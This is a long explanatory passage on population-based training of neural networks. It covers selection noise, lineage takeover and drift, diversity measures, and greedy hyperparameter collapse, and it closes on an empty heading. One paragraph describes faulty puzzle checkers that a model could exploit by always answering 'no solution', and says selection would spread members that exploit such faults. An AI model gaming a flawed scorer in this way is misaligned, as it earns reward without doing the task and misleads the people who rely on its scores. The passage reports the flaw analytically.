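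Illium, Zorn and colleagues (2022) recount in *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* that random networks repeatedly applied to themselves usually end with weights of zero or infinity. For example, a network with a single weight w multiplies its input by w, so applying it to itself turns w into w². Starting from 0.9, the weight goes to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and on towards zero. Starting from 1.1, it overflows a 32-bit floating-point number on the tenth application. Gradient descent can instead train random networks to reproduce their own weights, with errors of 10⁻⁷ or less.

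Gabor and colleagues also put many such networks together in a "soup", where one network can process another's weights and overwrite them with the result. Their code for one experiment runs a soup of 100 networks for 1,000 rounds. In each round, the program puts a new random network in place of any whose weights have diverged, without needing a score or ranking.

The program also deletes networks whose weights have all gone to zero. These need a separate rule because a network of zeros outputs zero for every weight and so copies itself perfectly. Ranking networks by copying error would put this useless network first.

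Divergence can spread through a soup of networks. In *Social Neural Network Soups with Surprise Minimization*, Zorn, Illium and colleagues (2023) trained ten networks to predict what the others would do to them. They report that a couple of early overwrites were enough to make the whole soup diverge, because each damaged network caused large prediction errors, and therefore large updates, in the others. As the soup diverged, its weights grew steadily in size. *Self-Adaptive Robustness of Applied Neural-Network-Soups*, by Zorn, Altmann and colleagues, describes a later soup in which each network adjusted how often it interacted according to its own recent losses, which made the soup more stable.

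### Why training loss is a poor guide to skill

Training loss can be a misleading way to rank members, although using it would take little extra compute because training already calculates it. The peon that never left its base had a perfect loss, and a learner's loss can rise when it improves. For example, when a peon first finds the northern mine, its old predictions become wrong and its loss jumps.

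The deeper trouble is that each learner chases its own target. Many methods train a Q-network, which predicts the future reward that follows each possible action. The training target for action a in situation s is

y = r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and Q̄ is a frozen earlier copy of the network. The loss is the squared difference between y and the network's prediction Q(s, a). Two learners with different frozen copies have different targets, and comparing their losses is like comparing marks from two different exams.

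Vincent and colleagues removed this obstacle by giving every network the same target. Their method, AdaQN, trains several Q-networks with different hyperparameters on the same data. At regular intervals, the network with the lowest accumulated loss since the last change supplies the next shared target. The targets are still noisy, but the noise affects all the networks equally:

average of (y − Q)² = (ȳ − Q)² + variance of y

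Here ȳ is the average target. Suppose y is 0 or 10 with equal chance, so ȳ is 5 and the variance is 25. A network that predicts 5 has a loss of 25, and one that predicts 7 has a loss of 29. Both losses are high, but the better prediction still has the lower one. Vincent and colleagues prove that ranking by loss picks the network closest to the true target, provided the sampled targets average to the true target for every situation and action in the data.

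AdaQN selects without cloning. The losing networks keep their weights and continue learning towards the winner's target, so no lineage ends. They still need some experience of their own, so although the winner usually chooses the actions, a randomly picked network sometimes does, less often as training goes on. When the researchers always let the winner choose in a simulated moon-landing game, AdaQN did only about as well as the best single network.

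With the random choices on, AdaQN beat all four single networks in that game over the whole of training. On six simulated robot tasks with sixteen combinations of settings, it finished with a higher score than thirteen of the sixteen separate runs. On the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper, it mostly chose settings that do badly when trained alone, but it still beat every separate run over the course of training. On another robot, HalfCheetah, choosing the target network at random worked slightly better than choosing by loss.

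Vincent and colleagues also tested the error as a fitness score in an ordinary selection loop. They started from SEARL, an earlier population method that ranks its members by letting them play. They kept its copying and mutation rules but replaced the game scores with the errors and the training step with their own. This version beat SEARL on six Atari games with five networks and 40 million frames of experience. They attribute SEARL's worse result to its weak members, which used up playing time and filled the shared buffer with poor data. Random search did as well as AdaQN at 40 million frames and fell behind only with longer training.

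AdaQN's errors measure how closely a network matches the shared target, so they are comparable only within one group of learners. The method also can't tune the reward, and it needs more memory and computation for the additional networks.

### Culling without cloning

An engineer can also remove weak members without copying strong ones. *Successive halving* trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best fraction, gives the survivors more training and repeats. Despite the name, it often keeps a third rather than a half. Starting with 81 configurations:

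| Total training per survivor | Configurations still running |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 81 |
| 3 units | 27 |
| 9 units | 9 |
| 27 units | 3 |
| 81 units | 1 |

If each survivor continues from its checkpoint, the whole search costs 297 units. Training all 81 configurations to the end would cost 6,561.

The basic version has to wait for every configuration in a round to finish. ASHA, the asynchronous version, lets a free machine promote any configuration in the top third of the results so far at its level. If there is none, the machine starts a new configuration at the lowest level. Some early promotions are mistakes because few results are available. Mistaken pauses are easier to undo, since a paused configuration keeps its checkpoint and can continue if its rank improves.

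The survivors of successive halving are all different because each comes from its own lineage. But the population keeps shrinking, and the method can't combine one member's weights with another's settings or change a setting during training. It saves the most computation when a search begins with many bad configurations. Population-based training suits problems in which the best settings change during training.

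### Late bloomers

Successive halving assumes that early scores predict final ones. It can therefore remove a learner that would eventually reach 90 points and keep one that improves four times as fast but levels off at 60.

| Training | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 11 | 4 |
| 3 units | 27 | 13 |
| 9 units | 50 | 33 |
| 27 units | 60 | 67 |

These curves cross after about 22 units. By then the slow learner has lost three comparisons, and a rule that keeps only the top third may well have removed it. Population-based training would overwrite it for the same reason, possibly within a few rounds.

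Rankings change with the length and conditions of training. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) found that the order of hyperparameter settings often differed between training regimes, and that the best choice could change dramatically from one Atari game to another. The paper suggests that the shifting data and targets of reinforcement learning may be the cause. A removal rule tuned on a few games therefore may not suit another.

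The usual protection against premature removal is a grace period before the first removal, such as the 200 million steps in DexPBT. This also delays the removal of members that will not recover, so it uses more computing time. Keeping the checkpoints of removed members uses less, and lets the engineer revive one if the leaders stop improving.

### What noise does to selection

Suppose forty members are equally skilled and average 100 points per episode, with a standard deviation of 20. If each member's score is its average over ten episodes, the scores have a standard deviation of 20/√10, or about 6.3. The highest of forty draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 114 and the bottom score about 86. Truncation selection that copies the top eight members over the bottom eight does not improve the population's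 skill, and the leader will average about 100 over the next ten episodes.

The same effect causes errors in any rule that compares a member's current score with its own best score. After forty evaluations, a member whose skill never changes will have a best score about 2.2 standard deviations above its average. An ordinary score may then look like a collapse, so the member's recent average is a safer reference than its best score.

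Real populations contain both skill and luck. Plant and animal breeders face the same mixture, and estimate their progress with the *breeder's equation*:

R = i × h² × σ

R is the expected gain in the next generation, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The selection intensity i says how many standard deviations the chosen parents score above the average, which is about 1.4 for the top 20%. The heritability h² is the share of the variance in scores that the offspring inherit. For exact copies of controllers,

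h² = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

Suppose the members' true skills have a standard deviation of 5 points and episodes vary as before. The table shows how far the top 20% appear to lead the average and how much of that lead their copies keep.

| Episodes per score | Apparent lead | Inherited share | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.9 | 6% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 38% | 4.3 |
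| 40 | 8.3 | 71% | 5.9 |
| 160 | 7.3 | 91% | 6.7 |

When scores are noisier, the leader's measured score is higher but the real gain from copying it is smaller. Scoring over more episodes increases the real gain, but with diminishing returns, because even perfect scores would give a lead of only 7 points. The population's average rises by less than the parents' lead because only a fifth of the members are replaced. With ten episodes, the removed members are on average 4.3 points below the mean and their replacements 4.3 above it, so the average rises by about 1.7 points.

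Copies can inherit the benefits of luck during training, but not of luck during scoring. If a peon finds the northern mine by accident while training, its weights change and every copy inherits the discovery, but a high score that came from meeting no enemies during the ten evaluation episodes gives its copies no advantage. Selection is therefore good at spreading lucky discoveries, but only when the scores are accurate enough to identify them.

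Copying also makes selection less reliable, because as members become alike, their differences in skill shrink while the effect of luck on their scores stays the same. If the standard deviation of skill in the example fell from 5 points to 1, then with ten episodes the inherited share would fall from 38% to about 2%, and selection would be close to random.

When people do the scoring, the noise can grow as members converge, because people judge similar behaviour inconsistently. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, simulated judges who make mistakes when two behaviours earn similar returns. Methods that train a single agent got much worse, while a population deliberately kept varied was considerably more robust.

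Averaging can't correct a scorer that always errs in the same direction. Xu and colleagues checked the puzzle benchmark Enigmata and found that about half the sliding-tile boards in one family had no solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks for that family. The checker for magic squares rejected almost half of its own reference answers. Xu and colleagues corrected these faults before their experiments. Selection on the uncorrected scores would have spread any member that happened to exploit the faults.

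### Population-Based Post-Training

Xu and colleagues combined many of these precautions in Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT), a method for the later stage of training language models, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward. They compared eight connected learners with eight that trained separately, with equal computing resources for both groups.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Hours per learner |
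|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | Logic puzzles | Qwen3.5-4B | 66 |
| Nemotron | Mathematics, science, programming and instructions | Qwen3.5-4B | 66 |
| AppWorld | Writing code to operate everyday apps | Qwen3.5-4B | 66 |
| Gaia2 | Personal-assistant work with email and calendars | Qwen3.5-9B | 90 |

Each learner used four graphics processors, so each group had 2,112 processor-hours, or 2,880 on Gaia2. Members compare scores at equal running time because settings such as the batch size change how long each step takes. Comparing the latest checkpoints would favour members that had used more computing.

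A member can be replaced only after 30 minutes and three training iterations, and only if at least half the population has scores to compare. Any change to its settings starts a pause of at least 40 minutes. Even then, it must rank in the bottom quarter and trail the best member by more than

max(standard deviation of the scores, 5% of the best score)

If a member's gap to the best score is too small to trigger copying but exceeds the larger of 2% of the best score and a tenth of the standard deviation, the member keeps its weights and only changes its settings. With eight members scoring 78, 77, 77, 76, 76, 75, 74 and 60, the standard deviation is about 5.5. The member at 60 copies a donor, while the member at 74 is 4 points behind the best and only gets new settings. Truncation at 25% would have overwritten both.

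The standard deviation in this rule can't protect the lowest member, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores is always larger than the standard deviation. Only the 5% margin can, and it is small relative to the noise when the test set is small. On AppWorld, a validation score comes from 55 tasks, each attempted twice. At a success rate of 80%, chance can give the score a standard error of nearly 4 points, and the 5% margin is only 4 points. On Enigmata, with 229 tasks attempted twice, the standard error is at most about 2 points.

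Donors come from the current top 30% and from up to ten saved checkpoints that scored at least as well as the current leader. The saved checkpoints may include the failing member's own, so it can be rolled back to an earlier state. But checkpoints with record scores are the most likely to have scored well by luck, and they remain available for the whole run. The failing member copies the donor's weights and optimiser state, takes each setting from itself or the donor with equal probability, and then changes some settings at random.

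The researchers ran the comparison on Enigmata once with carefully tuned settings and once with deliberately poor ones, including a doubled learning rate. They also tested a version that copied members but never changed settings. The table shows accuracy on test puzzles, averaged over the last fifth of training.

| Starting settings | Method | Average member | Best member | Worst member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
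| Tuned | Separate runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Tuned | Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Tuned | PBPT | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Poor | Separate runs | 40.9% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.1% | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Poor | PBPT | 76.4% | 76.7% | 75.8% |

With good settings, the member with the highest validation score hardly gained anything, so an engineer who runs eight copies and keeps only the best would notice little difference. The member with the lowest score gained four points. With poor settings, copying alone prevented most of the collapse. With copying alone, every learner had the same settings, so copying presumably helped by returning failing members to weights from before their decline. Changing the settings as well added another six points, and the median learning rate ended at about a quarter of its starting value.

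The gains for a single chosen model were larger on the other benchmarks for which the researchers give such figures, with one exception.

| Test set | Average member, separate → PBPT | Best member, separate → PBPT | Worst member, separate → PBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 49.3 → 60.6 | 56.8 → 62.0 | 44.5 → 60.9 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 → 84.7 | 78.5 → 86.9 | 65.1 → 80.4 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 → 63.2 | 68.4 → 64.2 | 42.1 → 67.2 |

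On AppWorld's challenge tasks, the member with the best validation score did four points better without PBPT than with it. Within the PBPT population, the member with the worst validation score beat the one with the best on these tasks. When copying has made the members this similar, a ranking from 55 validation tasks may be mostly noise. On Gaia2, PBPT's average was also higher.

Varying the settings without copying was risky. On Nemotron, learners that started with altered settings and trained separately averaged 45.9%, below the 49.3% of learners that all used the tuned settings. Letting weak members keep changing their settings without copying raised the average to 52.2%, but the worst member reached only 38.6%. Full PBPT averaged 60.6%, and a repeat with a different seed reached 59.8%. PBPT could also change the test temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words. With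 the temperature fixed, the average was 58.6%, so most of the gain did not come from changing it.

The final test scores of PBPT population members were much closer together than those of separate runs. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B model on Nemotron, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for PBPT members and 3.4 for separate runs.

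## How repeated copying reduces a population to one ancestor

Each time one member overwrites another, the copied member's lineage gains a place and may push a different lineage out of the population. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the complete family trees of an image-generation run and an Atari run. In each run, every network remaining at the end descended from a single initial network. Some side branches were large and lasted a long time before they died out.

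With copying alone, the number of lineages can never rise. Each copy has one parent and replaces one other member. If that member was the last of its lineage, the number of lineages falls by one; otherwise it stays the same. A lineage with no members cannot return, because there is nothing left to copy. Changing a copy's hyperparameters or adding noise to its weights does not start a new lineage, because the altered copy still descends from its parent. Eventually every lineage but one dies out.

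Two practices complicate the reduction to one ancestor. A cross between two members, as in the peon game, has two ancestors, and a program that keeps old checkpoints can copy one to revive a lineage that has no running members. Without either practice, all but one lineage eventually disappear, and how fast this happens depends on whether one of them is really better than the rest.

### When one lineage always ranks top

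Take a population of 40 with truncation selection at 20%, so that in each round the bottom eight members each copy a random member of the top eight. One lineage starts with a single member and always outranks the others. Its expected size is

1 → 2 → 4 → 8 → 16 → 24 → 32 → 40

While the lineage has eight members or fewer, they all rank in the top eight. If it holds two of those places, it receives on average two of the eight new copies, so it doubles. Once it holds all eight, it gains eight members a round, the most the rule allows. Takeover lasts about seven rounds, or in general about log₂ r + N/r − 1 rounds when r of N members are replaced each round.

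These sizes are averages, and luck matters most at the start. The chance that none of the eight copiers picks the leader in the first round is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. Missing the leader only delays the takeover, because truncation never overwrites a member at the top. If all eight pick the leader, the takeover needs five rounds.

Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, called this quantity the takeover time: the number of generations until copies of the best member fill all but one place, when selection acts alone. Rudolph (2000), in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, counts until the copies fill every place. For tournaments among s members in a population of n, Goldberg and Deb found

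takeover time ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

In tournament selection, each place in the next generation goes to a copy of the best of s randomly drawn members. The leader's copies miss a place only if none of the s draws picks one, so if the other members make up a share Q of the population, their share in the next generation is Qˢ on average. With 40 members, one leader and tournaments of two, Q starts at 0.975 and falls to about 0.04, between one and two members, after seven generations. The approximation (ln n + ln ln n)/ln s, where n is the population size, gives a takeover time of 7.2 generations.

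The binary tournament in population-based training follows nearly the same equation, since an outsider remains an outsider only if its random opponent is one too. Tournaments and truncation therefore both take about seven rounds, although tournaments overwrite far more members per round. Truncation is as fast because it copies only the top members, while tournaments also make many copies of mid-ranked ones.

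Goldberg and Deb saw the same effect in Genitor, a 1989 algorithm that repeatedly replaces the worst member of its population. Even if Genitor chose parents without regard to rank, the best lineage would grow by a factor of at least e, about 2.7, over as many replacements as the population has members. They traced this growth to the rule of replacing only the worst member, and suspected that early convergence had led Genitor's designer to use large or multiple populations.

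### When ranks are pure noise

Lineages also disappear when no member is better than any other. Biologists call the cause genetic drift, meaning chance changes in how common a variant is. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares it to rare surnames dying out in small villages. Researchers who study genetic algorithms also call drift "selection noise". Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, propose a "noise takeover time" to measure it.

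Its speed in the 40-member population follows from one probability, the chance c that two randomly chosen members had the same parent in the last round. A member that was not overwritten counts as its own parent. Two kinds of pair share a parent:

- A top member and its copy. Each of the r replaced members copied exactly one top member, which gives r pairs.
- Two replaced members that copied the same donor. There are r(r − 1)/2 pairs of replaced members, and each pair chose the same donor with probability 1/r, which gives (r − 1)/2 pairs on average.

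Together that is (3r − 1)/2 pairs, out of N(N − 1)/2 pairs in the population, so

c = (3r − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With N = 40 and r = 8, c is 23/1560, or about 1.5%.

The survey *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) gives the general formula c = E[ν(ν − 1)]/(N − 1), where ν is the number of places a member fills after the round, including its own. The bottom fifth fill none and the middle three-fifths fill one, so ν(ν − 1) is zero for both. For the top fifth, it averages 2.875. Dividing by five to average over the whole population, and then by N − 1 = 39, gives 1.5% again.

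Two members descend from different founders only if they failed to share a parent in every round since the start. After t rounds, the chance of that is

D = (1 − c)ᵗ

which falls to one half after 47 rounds.

The time until one founder remains comes from following the members' ancestry backwards. While k separate ancestors remain, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could merge, and each merges with probability c per round. The wait for the next merger is therefore about 2/(k(k − 1)c) rounds. Adding up the waits from k = 40 down to k = 2 gives

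2(1 − 1/N) / c ≈ 132 rounds

This calculation assumes that mergers happen one at a time, which is slightly wrong in the first rounds, when up to eight founders vanish at once. When only two lineages are left, the last merger takes 68 rounds on average, about half the total. Each founder is equally likely to be the survivor.

*On multi-type Cannings models and multi-type exchangeable coalescents* (2023) defines 1/c as the effective population size. If a population is completely redrawn at random each round, its effective size equals its actual size. Here the effective size is 68 rather than 40 because each round leaves 32 of the 40 members unchanged.

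The derivation assumes that:

- ranks are fresh random draws each round, unrelated to ancestry;
- all members compare at the same moment;
- each replaced member picks its donor independently;
- nobody adds new founders.

The first assumption is the one that fails most often in real populations. Related agents have similar weights and tend to get similar scores, so selection copies or removes whole families together, and lineages disappear faster. Copying an agent only when it scores much higher than the one it replaces slows this loss.

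The random-removal control in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market nearly meets the assumptions. For twenty agents with two replaced per round, the same method predicts about six surviving lineages after 25 rounds, and they observed an average of 6.7.

### Population size, selection rules and real runs

Larger populations give much better protection against drift than against a clear leader. The table uses truncation at 20%.

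| Members | Replaced per round | Rounds to takeover by a clear leader | Rounds to one ancestor from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 32 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 66 |
| 40 | 8 | 7 | 132 |
| 80 | 16 | 8 | 266 |

Doubling the population roughly doubles the time that drift needs, but adds only one round to a takeover.

The number of rounds also depends on the copying rule. With 40 members, noise alone reduces the population to one ancestor after about 76 rounds of binary tournaments or 132 rounds of truncation. With a t-test at the 5% level, only about one comparison in forty leads a member to copy an opponent that was just lucky. Noise then causes about one copy per round, and reducing the population to one ancestor would take around 1,500 rounds. When the leader's advantage is large enough to pass the test every time, the t-test takes about seven rounds, as a tournament does. The t-test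 therefore separates real leads from lucky ones much better than the other two rules. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They argue that replacing weights too often reduces diversity, and copy only when the gap in fitness is large.

The image-generation run of Jaderberg and colleagues had 45 members and lasted 200 rounds, one every 5,000 steps for a million steps. If the scores had been pure noise, truncation would have left a single ancestor after about 150 rounds on average, and within 200 rounds in roughly four runs out of five. A single surviving founder is therefore weak evidence that this founder was better than the others. The learning curves were roughly flat in the second half of the run, so the ranking was probably quite noisy by then.

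Drift alone would also produce long side branches like these, since the last two lineages in a population of that kind coexist for 76 rounds on average. The branches are therefore weak evidence for Jaderberg and colleagues' interpretation, that the search considered several promising solutions before settling on one. Better evidence that copying helped comes from the scores marked along the tree, where almost every member improved on its parent, and from the comparison with random search.

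The Atari tree is harder to interpret. Those runs lasted 250 million agent steps with a round every 1 to 10 million steps, or 25 to 250 rounds. If the tree shows one of the populations of 80, noise alone would usually have taken longer to reduce it to one ancestor, so real differences between lineages probably explain much of the reduction. Some copies in the tree also fell far below their parents' scores, even late in training.

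Long runs go well past these limits. After a thousand rounds with 40 members and truncation at 20%, the chance that noise alone leaves two founders' lineages alive is about one in a million. A thousand rounds take under 17 hours at Ray's default interval of 60 seconds. With Ray's default cut of 25%, a population of 40 would be down to one founder's lineage in about an hour and three-quarters through noise alone, or in about seven minutes if one member clearly led.

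### How many members one round discards

Takeover time describes the whole process. Blickle and Thiele (1995) introduced a measure for a single round, the loss of diversity, which is the share of members that selection fails to pick as parents. They studied algorithms that redraw the whole population each generation. If truncation selects parents only from the best fraction T, the loss is about 1 − T. For tournaments of size t, they estimated

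t^(−1/(t−1)) − t^(−t/(t−1))

which is 0.25 for pairs.

Motoki (2002), in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, showed that Blickle and Thiele's estimate of the loss of diversity under tournament selection is too low. They had worked from the expected distribution of scores after selection, which leaves out good members lost by chance, such as a strong member that is never drawn for a tournament. Motoki instead added up each member's chance of not being selected. For large populations, this gives a loss of (1 − e⁻²)/2, or 43%, for tournaments of two. For truncation selection, which keeps the top fraction T, it gives (1 − T) + Te^(−1/T), which is close to the earlier estimate when T is small.

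The last column of the table shows the measure for population-based training, where a member disappears only if it is overwritten and no other member has copied it.

| Rule | Blickle and Thiele, whole population redrawn | Motoki, whole population redrawn | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of parents | no estimate | 37% | – |
| Tournaments of two | 25% | 43% | 37% |
| Truncation, top 20% as parents | 80% | 80% | 20% |

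"Truncation at 20%" therefore discards four-fifths of the population in a classical genetic algorithm but only one-fifth in population-based training, where the middle 60% continue undisturbed.

The measure counts members and ignores their ancestry. Discarding eight unrelated founders and discarding eight near-identical clones both score 20%, although the first removes eight lineages and the second may remove none.

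### What a common ancestor implies

After one founder's descendants fill the population, copying continues among them. A later descendant then becomes the ancestor of the whole population, and after that a still later one. Diversity depends on how far back the most recent common ancestor is, because its descendants have had only that long to become different.

In the 40-member example, the most recent common ancestor is typically about 130 rounds back if ranks are random, but only about seven if each new leader takes over at once. With the Atari intervals, seven rounds take 7 to 70 million agent steps of a 250-million-step run.

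Clones can diverge again as they train, and Gilestro showed that they can acquire complementary skills. He started from one language model with half a billion weights and trained three small sets of extra weights to add to it, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. The model that combined all three sets scored 0.65 across all the tasks, while the best model with only one set scored 0.59.

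However, they had trained on different tasks, and no selection acted on them. In population-based training, the clones usually train on the same task, and the algorithm soon overwrites a clone whose changes don't improve its performance right away.

Continued training also may not recreate what a lost lineage had learned. Gilestro calls this a ratchet, because once every member has lost something, no copy remains to rebuild it from. In his simulation of inheritance, a population that took its own depleted output as its new reference never recovered the lost items, whatever real data it received afterwards. In a separate experiment, the first image generator trained on handwritten digits, and each later one trained only on the previous one's drawings. Within fifteen generations, the number of kinds of digit drawn fell from thirty to one. When real digits made up about 10% of each generation's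 training data, all thirty kinds survived.

For some methods, a narrow ancestry does little harm. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes PCE, a method that improves language-model agents on the coding benchmark Polyglot. In all three runs, the best agents came from a lineage that was in place by the second generation. In two runs, a single first-generation agent was the parent of almost every later child. In three cases, the parent of a best agent had solved fewer tasks than the population median at the time.

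GEA, a rival method, had similarly concentrated ancestry, with one agent as the parent of 14 of the 16 later children, but it did worse than PCE. The paper attributes the difference to PCE diagnosing a parent's failures from records of the whole population's attempts at each task. Those records can preserve what other lineages tried even after PCE stops breeding from them. Ordinary population-based training copies only weights and settings, so it keeps no such records.

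### Four kinds of diversity

A population with one ancestor can still vary in other ways, and each calls for its own measure.

| Diversity of | Usual measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Share of members descended from each founder | Ignores everything learned since the lineages split |
| Weights | Distance between the members' weights | Different weights can produce identical behaviour |
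| Hyperparameters | Spread of each setting across members | Describes how members will learn, not what they do now |
| Behaviour | Differences in actions, or in situations reached | Depends heavily on what the measure compares |

For ancestry, the log of who copied whom is enough. Population geneticists use

H = 1 − Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the population descended from founder i. H is the chance that two random draws from the population belong to different lineages. If three founders remain with 20, 10 and 10 of the 40 members, H is 1 − (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or 0.625. When one founder remains, H is zero, however much its descendants differ.

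Weights are also easy to compare, but the distance between them can misrepresent how differently two networks behave. Suppose each hidden unit is written as a pair of numbers, its input weight and its output weight. A network with units (1, 2) and (3, 4) computes the same function as one with units (3, 4) and (1, 2), yet the Euclidean distance between their weights is 4. Networks with nearly identical weights can also behave differently. If a policy rates two actions at 1.00 and 0.99 and always takes the higher-rated one, a tiny change in its weights can reverse its choice. Weight distance is more meaningful between recent clones, whose units are still in the same order, than between unrelated founders.

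Gilestro tested whether such distances predict how much accuracy is lost when two models are merged, using 39 pairs of language-model specialists. In some pairs, the models had learned contradictory conventions, such as one answering a two-way question with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2". Other pairs had trained for longer on different tasks, or had shared training data. The loss was concentrated in the contradictory pairs. Measures taken by putting the same questions to both models tracked the loss, but measures taken from their weights did not. The sample was too small to show which individual measure was best.

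Hyperparameters can stay varied even after every member descends from one ancestor, because each copy is made with altered settings. In the noise-only example, two members last shared an ancestor 68 rounds ago on average, and each lineage has been copied about 14 times since. If each copy multiplies a setting by 0.8 or 1.2, the two members' values will typically differ about threefold. When one member's descendants take over quickly, differences have much less time to build up.

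Because these changes are multiplicative, it makes sense to measure the spread on a logarithmic scale. For settings with a fixed list of options, counting the members that use each option is enough. Xu and colleagues tracked both kinds of setting. In their run on logic puzzles, the median learning rate rose early and then fell. Members kept trying both training objectives, GSPO and RLOO, throughout the run without settling on one.

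### Policies that look alike and score as different

Behavioural diversity matters most to engineers who need members with different abilities, and it is the hardest kind to measure. The obvious method compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in the same situations. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) show in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* that this method can rate policies as very different when a person watching them could hardly tell them apart.

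One example is a simulated football match in which a player far from the ball does nothing useful. If that player takes random actions, a diversity measure based on actions records a large difference, although the attack goes exactly as before. Training that rewards a high diversity score can therefore produce members that differ only in how an idle player moves.

In a second example, an agent must cross a five-by-five grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Three policies all take a shortest possible route. Two zigzag along the diagonal, and the third follows the edge. To a person, the two diagonal routes look similar and the edge route looks different. Fu and colleagues used several measures to compare the diagonal routes with each other and a diagonal route with the edge route.

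| Measure | Two diagonal routes | Diagonal and edge routes |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of a person | Small difference | Large difference |
| Actions, straight-line (L2) distance | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Actions, earth mover's distance | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Positions, straight-line (L2) distance | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Positions, earth mover's distance | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Both measures based on actions put the comparisons in the wrong order. The diagonal policies often choose different moves, with one going right then down while the other goes down then right, but these differences cancel out and the agents stay close together. The measures based on positions give the same order as the person.

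Comparing policies only by which squares they visit also fails, because it ignores how far apart the squares are. Two other routes in the grid share no squares with the edge route, so they count as equally different from it, even though one runs close beside it and the other stays far away.

Fu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance between the situations that two policies reach:

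D(πᵢ, πⱼ) = E[g(d(s, s′))]

Here s is a situation reached by policy πᵢ and s′ is one reached by πⱼ, d is the distance between them, g is a function that grows with distance, and E averages over pairs of situations. A population of 40 requires comparing 780 pairs of policies, each on freshly recorded behaviour.

The method needs a sensible distance measure to start from, such as the number of squares between two positions in a grid. Fu and colleagues mostly assume that the program knows where the objects are. When a policy receives only images, a small turn of the camera can change nearly every pixel while the state of the game stays the same, so the engineer first has to find or learn a description of the scene in which similar situations lie close together.

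## Why selecting on short-term results can lose in the long run

Population-based training ranks members by their scores at each selection round, so settings that raise the score before the next round displace settings that would have raised it more later on. Jaderberg and colleagues described their own method as "inherently greedy". A greedy method takes the best immediate option at each step without looking ahead. Scoring members over more episodes doesn't help, because even a perfectly accurate measure of current performance can be a poor predictor of later performance.

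An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A learner's score is 100 minus two penalties. The first is its distance from a good solution, which starts at 60 points, and the second is jitter, caused by updates too large for the learner to settle. With a high learning rate, the distance halves every 10 million steps and the jitter penalty is 20 points. With a rate ten times lower, the distance halves every 100 million steps and the jitter penalty is 2 points.

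| Steps trained | Low rate from the start | High rate | High rate, lowered at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 38 | 24 | 42 |
| 10 million | 42 | 50 | 68 |
| 50 million | 56 | 78 | 96 |

If members can choose only between these two rates, a program that selects every million steps picks the low rate in the first round, by 38 to 24, and ends at 56. A program that selects every 10 million steps picks the high rate in the first round, by 50 to 42, then the low rate in the second, and reaches about 75 by 50 million steps. The best plan is to keep the high rate until the end and then lower it, but a member that does this loses in the first round if selection happens every million steps, and in the second if it happens every 10 million.

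### Hyperparameter collapse

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, describe two ways greedy selection traps a population. One is hyperparameter collapse, which usually affects the learning rate. It starts when a random change lowers one copy's learning rate. That copy jitters less and its score jumps, so the weakest members copy it, including its low rate, at the next round. Their rates then change at random again, and the copies with even lower rates tend to win the following round.

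In the example, this doesn't stop by itself. Multiplying the low rate by 0.8 removes 0.4 points of jitter and loses less than 0.1 points of progress over the next million steps, so the lower rate is selected again. Multiplying it by 1.25 would give a net gain after about five million steps, but a program that selects every million steps overwrites the copy with the higher rate before then. Eventually, every member is refining the solution nearest to it.

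The entropy cost can collapse in the same way. Lowering it lets a policy stick to the best actions it knows, which raises its score immediately but stops it from searching for better ones.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured how much short-term selection lowers accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. They trained 50 image classifiers and let population-based training adjust only the learning rate. The standard hand-made schedule keeps the rate high at first, then divides it by ten at the 30th, 60th and 80th passes through the photographs. Population-based training compared members about every two passes and cut the rate from the start. New networks trained from scratch on its schedule classified 71.7% of the test photographs correctly, against 76.6% for new networks trained on the hand-made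 schedule.

### Diversity collapse

Cloning can trap a population even if the settings never change. Doulazmi and colleagues call this diversity collapse. It happens in tasks with several decent solutions separated by worse ones. When one member finds a decent solution early, its copies replace members that were moving toward other solutions. If the bottom quarter copies the top quarter each round, a clear leader's copies fill a population of 32 in about six rounds.

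One such trap in Humanoid, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, is running on one leg, which earns a good reward. A robot that starts to use its other leg scores much worse at first, and selection removes it before it learns to run properly. In one run that Doulazmi and colleagues examined, the reward stopped improving after 340 million steps. They attribute this to this kind of trap combined with a collapsing learning rate, because a robot that takes small learning steps and rarely varies its actions is unlikely to escape.

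### Population-based training against random search

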